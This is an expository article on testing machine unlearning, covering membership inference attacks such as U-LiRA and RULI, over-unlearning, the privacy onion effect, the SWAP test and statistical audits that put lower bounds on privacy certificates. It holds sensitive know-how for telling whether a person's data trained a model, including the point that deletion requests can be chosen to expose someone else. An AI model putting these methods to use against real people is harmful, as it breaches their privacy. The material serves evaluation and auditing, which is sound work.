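Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced the original membership inference attack on classifiers in 2017. Their attacker trains shadow models, which imitate the target but have known training data, and then trains a classifier to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on their training examples from their outputs on other examples. Many papers on unlearning don't use shadow models. In a version by Meghdad Kurmanji and colleagues, the tester takes half of the forget set and an equal number of test examples, fits a logistic regression to the unlearned model's losses on them, and measures how well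 it classifies the other half. In other papers, the tester tunes a threshold on the model's confidence, or trains a classifier on retained and test examples and applies it to the forgotten ones.

Grimes, Abidi and colleagues (2024), in *Gone but Not Forgotten*, reviewed the literature and found that the most common attack was a logistic regression on losses, and that papers almost always reported its accuracy or recall, both of which are averages. Suppose an attacker can identify 3% of cases with certainty and guesses at random on the rest. The accuracy is 51.5%, which looks like a near-perfect defence, but the people in the 3% are fully exposed. A better measure for them is how many forgotten examples the attacker can identify at a low false-positive rate, for instance while mistaking only 1% of never-seen examples for forgotten ones.

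### U-LiRA, step by step

A *per-example attack* builds a separate rule for each photo. The best known for unlearning is U-LiRA, which Hayes and colleagues adapted from LiRA, a 2022 likelihood-ratio attack on ordinary models. The tester attacks one photo as follows.

1. Draw a random training set that includes the photo, train a shadow model on it, unlearn the photo and record the photo's score.
2. Train another shadow model on the same data without the photo, and record the photo's score again.
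3. Repeat both steps many times. This gives a collection of scores from models that forgot the photo and another from models that never had it.
4. Fit a Gaussian (a bell curve) to each collection, with means $\mu_f$ and $\mu_n$ and standard deviations $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_n$.
5. Record the photo's score $o$ in the model under attack, and calculate how much better the "forgotten" curve explains it:

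$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\,\mu_f,\sigma_f^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\,\mu_n,\sigma_n^2)}, \qquad \Pr(\text{forgotten}) = \frac{\Lambda}{1+\Lambda}.$$

If the probability is above one half, the attacker guesses that the photo was in the training data.

Take the photo from before, with forgotten scores centred on 3, never-seen scores centred on 1 and a spread of 1 for both. Suppose the model under attack gives it a score of 2.5. This is 0.5 below the centre of the first curve and 1.5 above the centre of the second, so

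$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-0.5^2/2}}{e^{-1.5^2/2}} = \frac{e^{-0.125}}{e^{-1.125}} = e \approx 2.72.$$

The probability that the photo was forgotten is then 2.72 / 3.72, or about 73%. At a score of 2, halfway between the centres, the ratio is 1, so the attacker learns nothing from it.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933, shows that no other test catches more forgotten examples at the same rate of false alarms, provided the two distributions are right. U-LiRA replaces the full list of weights with a single score and assumes that the scores follow bell curves, and either shortcut can make it less accurate. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the forgotten scores had two separate peaks but the same mean and variance as the never-seen ones. U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time, while a test that estimated the shape of each distribution from the data was right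 nearly 80% of the time. For one real photo with lopsided scores, U-LiRA's accuracy was 50.1% and the other test's was 55.6%, so someone relying on U-LiRA alone would have declared the photo safe.

### An easy photo and a hard one

Building a separate rule for each photo helps because photos differ so much in difficulty. For example, one photo might show a tabby clearly, while another is a blurry shot of a cat half hidden behind a sofa. Models trained without the tabby photo give it a score of around 4, and models that have unlearned it give it around 6. For the blurry photo, the scores are around −2 and 0. The scores in each group have a spread of 1, so unlearning has left a trace of the same size for both photos.

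By symmetry, a logistic regression fitted to equal numbers of these scores puts its dividing line at 2. The tabby's score is nearly always above the line and the blurry cat's is nearly always below it. The attacker therefore answers "forgotten" for the tabby and "never seen" for the blurry cat, whether or not the model was trained on them, and is right 51% of the time. Moving the line to 5 raises accuracy on the tabby to 84%, but accuracy on the blurry cat is then no better than chance. With a separate line for each photo, at 5 for the tabby and −1 for the blurry cat, the attacker is right 84% of the time on both.

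The same variation is also a problem for unlearning methods, most of which aim at an average. SCRUB, a method by Kurmanji and colleagues, pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones while holding its predictions on the retain set steady. It stops when accuracy on the forget set is close to accuracy on similar unseen examples. That can happen while half of the forgotten photos still score too high and the other half score too low.

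### What the stronger attack found

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, so each photo was in the training data of about 128 of them. With each unlearning method, they made 40 unlearned versions of every network, each made to forget a different random 200 photos from the same class. This gave 10,240 unlearned networks per method. They used half as shadow models and attacked the other half. They compared U-LiRA with the best of the population attacks they tried, a logistic regression by Kurmanji and colleagues.

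Without any unlearning, the population attack and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time. The best unlearning methods were SCRUB and a sparsity-based method, which fine-tunes the network on the retain set while pushing as many weights as possible towards zero. Against these methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which earlier papers might have reported as successful unlearning. U-LiRA's advantage over chance was two to three times larger. For example, if the population attack scored 54%, U-LiRA would score between 58% and 62%. The population attack did worse even though the tester trained it on labelled outputs from the network under attack, which made its task easier.

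These figures count against the claim that the photos had been forgotten, but they also show that the best methods removed much of the original signal. Both attacks ranked the methods in roughly the same order, so an attack that takes little compute may be good enough for choosing between two methods, even when it is far too weak to show that either of them works.

The averages hide large differences between photos. With every method, some photos were easier to identify after unlearning than before. Results also vary by chance. For one photo, Hayes and colleagues made 100 unlearned networks that differed only in the order of the training batches. On average, U-LiRA gave a probability of more than 90% that the photo had been trained on and then unlearned, but it guessed wrong on ten of the networks. A tester who audited one of those ten would have passed a photo that the attack usually identifies.

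Repeating the test on many networks takes a lot of computation. Grimes and colleagues estimate that an earlier adaptation of LiRA needs more than 2.5 million unlearning runs per method. They suggest a version that needs only one unlearning run and no new shadow models for each query. It is weaker than the full attack but much stronger than logistic regression. In their preliminary tests, methods that resisted logistic regression did not necessarily resist stronger attacks.

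### Forgetting too much

In the same paper, Hayes and colleagues attacked PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary question-and-answer examples plus 300 written to be forgotten: 100 random strings, 100 invented pieces of private information (such as a named person's salary) and 100 false answers. The model memorised all 300. They then made it unlearn one group at a time, using two simple gradient-based methods, and ran the attacks after each pass through the data. The fine-tuning set was small enough for them to fine-tune 20 models with the extra examples and 20 without.

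U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at roughly 80% or above for the private information and the false answers, much higher than the population attack's. For the random strings, however, the scores of forgotten and never-seen strings overlapped after two passes, and U-LiRA mostly failed. Further unlearning kept raising the model's loss on the forgotten strings, well above its loss on never-seen strings. By the tenth pass, U-LiRA was as successful as before any unlearning.

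*Over-unlearning* occurs when a model does worse on forgotten examples than it would if it had never seen them. In an extreme case, the model gets the deleted cat photos wrong and every other cat photo right. A likelihood-ratio attack can detect this because it picks up differences from the never-seen scores in either direction. The unlearning method therefore has to stop when the scores match, and that point differs from one example to the next.

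Hayes and colleagues tried to solve this by giving each string its own stopping point. They calculated the typical loss for each string in models that weren't trained on it, and stopped unlearning the string once its loss reached that level. But the losses of many strings kept rising after they were dropped, because unlearning the remaining strings affected them too, and U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. This probably happened because the model was learning to give a high loss to any random string.

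That explanation is also a reason for some caution about the PaLM 2 results. The never-seen scores came from models that had not been through any unlearning. If unlearning raises the loss on every random string, never-seen strings would also have a high loss in an unlearned model, and an attacker with only that model would find it harder to tell them from deleted strings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the unlearned models differed from retrained ones, but weaker evidence that an outsider could have picked out the deleted strings.

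### The examples that stay

Many unlearning methods fine-tune the model on the retain set, which gives it more chances to memorise those examples. This can leave people who never asked for a deletion more exposed. Hayes and colleagues ran U-LiRA on the retained photos before and after unlearning. With SCRUB and the sparsity method, more than half of the photos became easier to identify as training data. NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, had the worst result, making nearly 70% of the retained photos easier to identify.

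In *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on image and tabular data. They saw it with SFTC, a method that fine-tunes on the retain set while deliberately confusing the model about the forget set. As the forgotten examples became harder to identify, the retained ones became easier to identify. SCRUB had little effect on retained examples in their tests, which seems to contradict Hayes and colleagues. But Tsiolakis and colleagues used a single attack classifier for all examples, which could easily miss changes that U-LiRA would detect. They recommend running the attack after every pass through the data, so that the operator can stop before over-unlearning begins.

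Some of the harm to retained examples would occur even with exact retraining. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) ran LiRA on CIFAR-10 and ranked all 50,000 photos by how easy they were to identify as training data. An attacker allowed one false alarm in 10,000 could identify 1.5% of the training photos, nearly all of them among the 5,000 most exposed. Among the other 45,000, the attacker could identify only 0.1%. After they removed the 5,000 most exposed photos and retrained, the attacker could identify 0.6% of the remaining photos, because photos that had been safe before were now exposed.

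The name comes from the idea that peeling off one layer of unusual photos reveals another. Carlini and colleagues ruled out the smaller dataset as the cause, because removing 5,000 random photos did not have this effect. They also ruled out noise, because they had averaged over 200,000 networks and two independent halves of these gave almost identical rankings. They favour the explanation that unusual photos hide one another. If a dataset contains ten photos of cats in costumes, a model trained without one of them can still learn about cats in costumes from the other nine. Once those nine are gone, the model can learn this only from the remaining photo, so it is easier to tell whether that photo was in the training data.

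For ten of the photos that became most exposed, removing just 25 chosen photos per target had more than half the effect of removing all 5,000. In one case, removing ten photos raised the attack's accuracy on an eleventh from 66% to 81%. Carlini and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by requesting deletions chosen to expose another person.

The result of a membership attack applies only to the exact dataset used to train the model. A photo that passes the test today can fail after other people's data is deleted, even if the operator retrains the model perfectly every time. The people whose data is most exposed may also be the most likely to request its removal, and those are the deletions that leave other people's data newly exposed.

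### Harder targets and two separate questions

Hayes and colleagues chose the photos to be forgotten at random, and most random photos are barely memorised. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead test vulnerable photos, which are especially easy to identify as training data. Their framework, RULI, finds these photos with ordinary LiRA, puts them in the forget set along with others that are hard to identify, and attacks only the vulnerable ones.

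RULI also splits the test into two attacks, which ask different questions.

- The *privacy attack* uses only unlearned models. The attacker has to tell whether the model was trained on a photo and then unlearned it, or never had the photo and unlearned something else.
- The *efficacy attack* compares a forgotten photo's score in an unlearned model with the score of a never-seen photo in a model that has not been through unlearning. It measures how far unlearning differs from retraining, and no outsider could carry it out.

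U-LiRA as written mixes the two, because it takes its scores for never-seen examples from retrained models and then applies them to an unlearned model. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, however, Hayes and colleagues took these scores from networks that had unlearned other photos, so the objection applies mainly to their work on PaLM 2. RULI also replaces the bell curves with distributions estimated from the data, so it can handle lopsided or two-peaked scores.

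Naderloui and colleagues tested each change separately on SCRUB, using CIFAR-10 and their own implementation of U-LiRA. The last column gives the share of forgotten photos that the attacker could identify at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Photos attacked | Attack | Accuracy | Identified at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from one class | U-LiRA | 53.75% | 1.13% |
| Random, from one class | RULI | 53.32% | 1.7% |
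| Vulnerable | U-LiRA | 62.8% | 8.6% |
| Vulnerable | RULI | 65.5% | 11.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the choice of photos. Switching to vulnerable photos raised U-LiRA's accuracy by nine percentage points, while switching from U-LiRA to RULI added less than three. Against the sparsity method, U-LiRA did slightly better than RULI on the vulnerable photos. Testers therefore gain most by attacking the photos that are hardest to forget, with whichever per-example attack is available. The figures in the last column are rough because each run used only a few hundred photos, so a 1% false-alarm rate amounts to two or three of them.

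How well SCRUB forgets a vulnerable photo also seems to depend on the other photos in the forget set. When the set contained only vulnerable photos, RULI's accuracy was 54.5%. When it also contained easy-to-forget photos, accuracy on the vulnerable ones rose to about 68%. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that SCRUB averages its updates over each batch, so the easy photos dilute the larger changes that the vulnerable ones need. Real deletion requests are likely to be similarly mixed.

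The two attacks can give very different results for the same method. The sparsity method resisted the privacy attack best, which was right 54.4% of the time, but the efficacy attack was right 81.1% of the time. An ordinary accuracy check on the forgotten photos would have missed this, because the network got 57.5% of them right, close to the 59.5% of a retrained one. The damage was to vulnerable photos that were supposed to stay, where accuracy was 45.1%, compared with 96.2% after retraining. Naderloui and colleagues blame the pruning of weights, but when they cut the share of weights pruned from about 60% to 7%, accuracy on these photos changed by only one or two points.

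RULI also worked on two small language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m, which Naderloui and colleagues fine-tuned and then made to forget sequences of seven tokens. Against one unlearning method based on gradient ascent, the attack identified up to 54% of the forgotten sequences at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They trained 60 shadow models for the attack, which would take too much compute to do for a large pretrained language model.

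### A game that retraining always wins

All of these attacks rest on the assumption that an accuracy of 50% means perfect forgetting. This is true for the best possible attacker with unlimited data, but a real attacker's accuracy on one particular forget set can be well above or below 50% even when the model has been perfectly retrained, because the forgotten photos may happen to look more or less like training data than the test photos do.

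*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) illustrates the problem using six data points, A to F. Three are in the forget set and three were never in the training data. An imperfect attack on a retrained model gives them, in order, these probabilities of having been forgotten: 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. The attack labels a point "forgotten" if its probability is at least 0.5, so it picks A, E and F. The retrained model was not trained on any of the six, so the attack gives the same answers whichever three were forgotten.

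We can now add two flawed unlearning methods. Both leave a trace that raises the attacker's probability for each forgotten point, the milder one by 0.1 and the worse one by 0.2. The attacker's accuracy is as follows.

| Method | A, B, C forgotten | D, E, F forgotten | Average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 33% | 67% | 50% | 0 |
| Mildly flawed | 50% | 67% | 58% | 1/6 |
| Worse | 67% | 67% | 67% | 1/3 |

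If A, B and C are the forgotten points, the mildly flawed method scores 50% and appears perfect, while retraining doesn't. If D, E and F are the forgotten points, all three methods get the same score, so subtracting the retrained model's score as a correction gives zero for every method. Only the average over both cases puts the methods in the right order.

Tu and colleagues build this averaging into the game. They divide a dataset at random into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two equal in size. They then average the attacker's signed advantage over all possible divisions, so a negative result on one division can cancel a positive result on another. Swapping the forget and test sets in any division gives another division with the same retain set, and therefore the same distribution of retrained models. Any bias that helps the attacker in one division hurts it by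 the same amount in the other, so every attacker has zero advantage against retraining. They define the quality of an unlearning method as one minus the largest advantage that any attacker achieves, so retraining always scores 1.

Nobody can run all possible divisions, but one pair is enough for the cancellation to work. Tu and colleagues call this the SWAP test. Two random divisions would not work, because some photos would be in the forget set both times. An attacker could memorise which ones and succeed even against a retrained model without looking at it.

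On CIFAR-10, retraining scored 0.993, almost exactly the value the theory requires. The best approximate method, selective synaptic dampening, scored 0.888. Fine-tuning or retraining only the last layer scored about 0.57, no better than leaving the model unchanged.

Leaving the model unchanged scored 0.587, which seems high, and Tu and colleagues attribute this partly to weak attacks. They used population-style attacks that judge one example at a time. Training a separate attack for each forgotten example would have taken too long, so they left that evaluation out. The score is also an average over photos, so a method would still score 0.97 if an attacker could identify 3% of them with certainty and had to guess about the rest.

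They also prove that a certificate limits the advantage in their game, to at most

$$2\left(1 - \frac{2-2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right).$$

With δ at zero, the bound is about 0.1 for ε = 0.1 and 0.92 for ε = 1. Above ε ≈ 1.1 it exceeds 1 and no longer limits anything. The experiments show that quality falls as ε rises, but they can't test the bound because their models had an ε of 50 or more.

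The SWAP test is more useful for comparing methods than for checking a real deletion. In a real deletion, users' requests determine the forget set, and swapping it with a test set requires training a second model from scratch on the test data. An operator who has the resources to do that could have retrained without the forget set instead. Tu and colleagues' general theorems also assume that the forget set is random, so they do not cover requests to remove a whole class. And since the score depends on the best attack tried, adding a stronger attack can lower a method's score but never raise it.

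## What a failed attack shows, and how attacks bound ε from below

When an attack on an unlearned model does no better than chance, testers usually conclude that the model has forgotten the data. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. If the data still influenced the model, this attack would detect it.
2. The attack detected nothing.
3. So the data no longer influences the model.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is a measurement. But the first is an assumption about the attack, and a failed attack provides no evidence for it. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) explains why testers rely on such assumptions. The formal definition compares distributions over models with millions or billions of weights. This comparison is too hard to do directly, so evaluations check some of the definition's consequences. A method that satisfies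 the definition will pass such a check, but so can a method that doesn't.

### How an attack can miss what is there

An attack may fail because it is weak. *UNO* (2025), which proposes unlearning methods for image generators, includes an attack that treats a low loss as a sign that an example was in the training data. On handwritten digits, the attack's advantage over chance was only 5.36% before any unlearning. It could barely detect data that had certainly been used for training, so its failure after unlearning is very weak evidence that the model has forgotten.

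Results can also differ sharply between attacks on the same model. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares three attacks that sort examples into forgotten, retained and never seen. It reports an F1 score for the forgotten examples, which combines the share of them an attack finds with the share of its "forgotten" labels that are correct. On a small language model that had unlearned by gradient ascent, the three attacks scored 56%, 51% and 10%, so a tester who ran only the third would have reported that the unlearning succeeded.

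Researchers disagree about whether a weak attack can at least rank unlearning methods. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) uses attacks that need little compute for this purpose, because they generally agreed with U-LiRA in experiments by Hayes and colleagues. But *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that changing the attack can change the ranking. Even a correct ranking wouldn't show that the top-ranked method had removed the data.

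A strong attack can miss a serious leak if the tester averages its results over many examples. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, describe a deliberately absurd privacy defence that protects everybody except one fixed person, and reveals whether that person was in the training data. In a test of this defence on 50,000 examples, the share of training examples that any attack identifies can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 1 in 50,000. Counting only confident identifications, at a low false-alarm rate, doesn't fix this, because the result is still averaged over everyone. Adding more protected people to the test can even make the defence look better.

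A failed attack also shows little if it was tried too few times. Suppose an attack makes no confident identification in 100 independent trials. If its true success rate were 3%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, because $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. So at 95% confidence, 100 failures rule out only rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures. These limits apply only to that attack and that kind of example. Testing 100 photos on one unlearned model does not give 100 independent trials of the unlearning method, because the photos share one training run and one unlearning run.

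Finally, a developer may have tuned the method to pass the test. Naderloui and colleagues adjusted every method they studied to bring its accuracy close to a retrained model's, which is common practice. After such tuning, similar accuracy isn't independent evidence of forgetting. On one mixed forget set, accuracy on the forgotten photos differed from the retrained model's by 7.75 percentage points after gradient ascent and 7.5 after SCRUB. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack identified 22.75% of the vulnerable forgotten photos after gradient ascent and 8.53% after SCRUB.

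A method can pass even a strong attack by making the model useless. Georgiev and colleagues point out that an unlearning method that turns the model into a random classifier will pass U-LiRA, because a random classifier treats forgotten and never-seen photos the same way.

### Controls, planted examples and adaptive attacks

Testers can make the first premise more plausible. The simplest way is to run a positive control, which is the same attack on the original model, where the data's influence is certainly present. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) show why this control matters in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, a language model from Meta, on 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron and then had it unlearn 1% of them. Their leakage score is the relative difference between an attack's AUC on the unlearned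 model and its AUC on a retrained one, so a perfect unlearning method scores 0.

A loss-based attack gave the model a score of 0.060 before any unlearning and 0.059 after unlearning with SCRUB. Both scores look close to perfect because the attack could detect little even before unlearning. SCRUB removed almost none of what it could detect.

Planted examples, often called canaries, are easier for an attack to detect. Wei and colleagues took the same emails and changed only the area code of the phone numbers, to one that appears just once in the Enron data, compared with 135,307 times for Houston's. The score before unlearning rose to 0.242, and SCRUB reduced it to 0.162. This was enough signal to show that SCRUB removed about a third of the leakage. Across most combinations of model, dataset, attack and unlearning method, leakage was at least 20% higher for emails with rare details than for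 random ones.

Gradient ascent scored −0.562 on the random emails because the model's loss on them had risen far above a retrained model's. A tester who looked only for low attack success would have counted this as an excellent result.

A positive control can give false reassurance. It shows only that the attack can detect the data's full influence, but unlearning may leave a much fainter trace. The unadapted attack in the earlier worked example would pass the control almost every time, yet it misses 93% of the unlearned models. A more demanding control would test the attack on models that have only partly unlearned the photo, to find out how faint a trace it can detect.

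The attack should also be adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows how the method works and adjusts to it. Aerni and colleagues re-tested five privacy defences on CIFAR-10. They adapted the attacks to each defence and aimed them at planted examples that imitated the most vulnerable data. They found about ten times as much leakage as the standard evaluation had, and the ranking of the defences changed completely. All five did worse than differentially private training with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless.

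Those defences were meant to protect the whole training set rather than delete part of it, but Naderloui and colleagues found a similar gap for unlearning in 2025. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their per-example attack identified on average about 12 times as many vulnerable CIFAR-10 photos as a population attack did.

With all these precautions, a failed attack is real evidence of forgetting, because the tester has shown what the attack would have detected. An attack that nobody has tried could still succeed.

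### How a successful attack refutes a claimed ε

A successful attack is easier to interpret, because it can contradict a certificate outright. Suppose an attack answers "yes" when it judges that a certain photo was in the training data. Two rates describe it:

- The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the probability of a "yes" when the operator trained on the photo and then unlearned it.
- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the probability of a "yes" when the photo was never in the training data.

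Both probabilities are over the randomness of training and unlearning. An (ε, δ) certificate applies to every set of models, including the set for which the attack answers "yes". It therefore requires $\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \delta$, which rearranges to

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

With δ = 0, an attack with a TPR of 1% and an FPR of 0.01% shows that ε is at least ln 100, or about 4.6, which refutes any certificate that claims a smaller ε. When both cases are equally likely, the attack's accuracy is only about 50.5%, because it answers "no" nearly every time. From that accuracy alone, a tester could conclude only that ε is at least 0.02. The stronger bound comes from the rare "yes" answers, which accuracy averages with the many "no" answers.

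Testers measure these rates on a limited number of models, so they can't put the raw figures into the formula. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attack that answers "yes" once, correctly, and never raises a false alarm. The measured FPR is zero, so the formula gives an infinite ε from one lucky guess. Testers instead use the lower end of a confidence interval for the TPR and the upper end of one for the FPR. The result is an *audit lower bound*, the smallest ε consistent, at a stated confidence, with how well the attack did.

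The intervals also limit what an audit of a given size can show. Even if an attack never raises a false alarm in $n$ trials, its FPR could still be as high as about $3/n$, so the audit lower bound can't be much higher than $\ln(n/3)$. Supporting an FPR of 0.01% takes about 30,000 models that never had the photo, with no false alarms on any of them.

Tramèr and colleagues used this method to audit a new way of training with differential privacy. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001, which was about 30 times better than the previous best. The auditors took an image of one digit, gave it a wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They trained 100,000 models with this image and 100,000 without it, and answered "yes" whenever a model's loss on the image was below 2.64. This produced 4,922 true positives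 and 174 false positives. With very wide confidence intervals, the TPR was at least 4.491% and the FPR at most 0.274%, so ε had to be above 2.79.

The cause was a coding error that made the noise too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. The auditors note that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claimed ε at 99% confidence. They add that a failed attack on this image would not have confirmed the claim, because the guarantee covers every possible image.

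Such errors are still a concern. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes a gap between the stated guarantees of privacy software and the protection it provides. It argues that tests based only on inputs and outputs work poorly on complicated programs, and proposes a debugging tool that also examines the steps in between.

### An auditor for unlearning

An audit that gets one answer from each trained model takes a lot of compute because it requires training many models. Auditors of differential privacy therefore randomly include or leave out each of many examples in a single training run, then guess which ones the model was trained on. One run is often not enough for a tight lower bound on ε. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) cites evidence that, for some algorithms, the bound stays below the true ε however many examples the auditor uses.

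In July 2026, Sarmasarkar and colleagues adapted this approach to unlearning. Their auditor makes many guesses in each of several runs. It can run the training and unlearning procedures as often as needed, and it knows the starting weights and the order of the training data, but not the random noise that the procedures add. In each run it can query only the final unlearned model, not the original. The audit has four steps.

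1. Divide a pool of candidate data into $m$ batches. In each run, pick half of them at random, train on these and the retain set, and then unlearn them. The other half are never used.
2. Query the unlearned model. As in U-LiRA, compare its scores on the candidate data with scores from earlier practice runs.
3. Answer "used" for the $r/2$ batches that look most like forgotten data and "never used" for the $r/2$ that look least like it. Abstain on the rest.
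4. Count the correct answers, which would be $r/2$ on average for pure guessing, and repeat over several runs.

An auditor can abstain to avoid uncertain guesses, but making too few guesses weakens the test. For gradient ascent with a forget set of 4,500 single photos, the lower bound was 17 with 100 guesses, 90 with 2,000 and 67 with 4,000.

The last step is a hypothesis test. With six batches, there are 20 ways to choose the three that were used. If the unlearning method has an ε of at most some value, any two of its models with the same retain set are within 2ε of each other, whichever batches the operator unlearned. The auditor's chance of naming the right three is then at most

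$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon}+19}.$$

That is 5% if ε is 0 and 28% if ε is 1. If ε is 1, the probability that an auditor names the right three in all ten runs is at most three in a million, so if it happens, the claim that ε is 1 or less is untenable. The full test also gives credit for partly correct answers. The audit lower bound is the largest ε at which a result this good would have a probability of no more than 5%.

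Using all the guesses together makes a large difference. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also tried a simpler audit that distinguishes two fixed forget sets and converts the error rates as in the previous section. After ten runs, the confidence intervals were so wide that its lower bound on ε would have been zero even if every guess had been right.

### Results on CIFAR-100 and Shakespeare

The image tests used a small network with about 55% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The auditor drew the forget sets from a pool of 4,500 photos, which was a random 10% of the training photos in one version and came almost entirely from different classes than the retained photos in the other. The text tests used a model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays, and the pool was the lines of 33 of 300 speaking roles. The table gives the audit lower bounds at 95% confidence.

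| Method | CIFAR-100, random photos | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Hessian method | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Noisy clipped fine-tuning (certified) | about 0 | about 0 | not tested |

A fifth method alternated between gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. Its lower bounds on ε were about 100 on random photos, between 0 and 66 with separate classes, and between 0.17 and 14.42 on Shakespeare, depending on the settings.

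This ε of 80 describes the whole forget set of 2,250 photos at once, so it does not mean that anybody could identify every deleted photo. For a single photo, an ε of 5 would already allow an attack that is right 99.3% of the time. Working backwards through the test shows that a bound of 80 corresponds to correct answers on about 66% of the 3,000 photos the auditor chose, and a bound of 142.5 to about 71%. These rates are far too high to be luck over so many guesses, so they rule out any useful certificate for the forget set as a whole. The exposure for one person with one photo in the set is real but much smaller.

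The Hessian method, by Binchi Zhang and colleagues, takes a Newton-style step and then adds noise. Its certificate assumes a convex loss, which a neural network doesn't have. On random CIFAR-100 photos, it had the highest lower bound on ε of any method tested, including those that never claimed a certificate. This is the clearest use of the audit, because the experiment exposes a valid proof applied where one of its conditions doesn't hold.

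With ten times the original noise, the Hessian method's lower bound on ε fell from 142.5 to 0.20, but the network's accuracy on test photos also fell, from 51% to 19%. The audit result alone would therefore make the method look successful even though the network had lost most of its accuracy.

Gradient ascent passed the audit on Shakespeare with a bound of 0.17. This failed attack is more informative than most because fine-tuning on the same data, with a bound of 16.06, served as a positive control. Working backwards again gives the auditor about 88 correct guesses out of 100 after fine-tuning and about 56 after ascent. The audit could therefore find traces in this kind of model, and it found few after ascent. But ascent did very badly on CIFAR-100, so an operator can't assume that a method that passes on one dataset will pass on another.

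### A near-zero bound at a certified ε of 100,000

Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited Koloskova and colleagues' noisy clipped fine-tuning at certified values of ε from 1 to 100,000. The audit's lower bound on ε was close to zero every time. They describe this as consistent with the certificates and present a sharp separation between certified and uncertified methods.

At ε = 100,000, the certificate offers no protection, because it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of $e^{100{,}000}$. The audit could not have refuted it, since that would have required a lower bound above 100,000, far higher than the audit could produce. For the certified methods, the auditor used six batches of 750 photos. The paper gives 4.00 as the highest possible bound for ten perfect runs with six batches, which matches the formula before the final division by two. After that division, the highest possible bound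 is about 2.0 for ten runs and about 3.2 for the 100 runs in this audit.

A near-zero bound may mean that the noise hides the forget set much better than the proof guarantees, which is plausible because worst-case proofs are often loose, or that the audit is too weak to detect what remains. The bound was already close to zero after the first noisy step, although the certificate for ε = 100,000 required 4,041 such steps. The experiment doesn't show whether one step was enough or the audit missed what remained. The audit at ε = 1 is more informative because it failed to refute the certificate even though it could have returned a bound as high as 3.2.

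The audit's design also exaggerates the difference between certified and uncertified methods. For the uncertified ones, the auditor made guesses about roughly 4,500 single photos, which makes very high bounds possible. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited gradient ascent with nine batches of 500 photos instead, its highest bound fell from 90 to 1.29. They also tested noisy fine-tuning with too little noise for any certificate, and an auditor that judged each batch separately found a bound of only 0.112, even after the first step. So a low bound from a few large batches doesn't distinguish a certified method from an uncertified one. The designs differ because single photos leave too faint a trace in a noisy model for the auditor to beat chance, but the resulting figures aren't comparable.

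The audit of Mu and Klabjan's rewinding method has a different weakness. The method's proof requires training on the full dataset at every step, and a network trained this way reached only about 4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, where random guessing gives 1%. The audit's lower bounds on ε were small, but they are weak evidence of forgetting because the network had learned so little in the first place.

An audit can therefore refute a guarantee but can't supply one. A certificate gives an upper bound on ε, and an audit gives a lower bound. If the audit's bound is higher than the certificate's, the proof, the code or one of the assumptions is wrong. If it is lower, the true ε lies between the two, and a better attack could still raise the lower bound.

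### Simpler losses and the cost of an audit

To find out how much of the gap comes from the auditor, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used convex losses, for which they could analyse the unlearning methods exactly. The auditor used the model weights directly and classified 200,000 test models, so the largest lower bound on ε it could establish was about 10.2.

The simplest method clipped a linear model's weights and added noise. The lower bound was 0.39 for a certified ε of 1, 2.50 for 10 and 9.53 for 50, so the certified ε was at most about five times the bound. The gap was much wider for a Newton method on a one-dimensional loss, where the bound was 2.33 for a certified ε of 100. The Newton step's actual error was only about a fifth of what the proof allowed for, so the method added more noise than it needed. With a logistic loss, the actual error was about 0.00003 times the allowed error, and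 the lower bound was zero. A large gap can therefore come from a loose proof even when the auditor is good. This makes a loose proof a more plausible explanation for neural networks too, but doesn't show that it is the right one.

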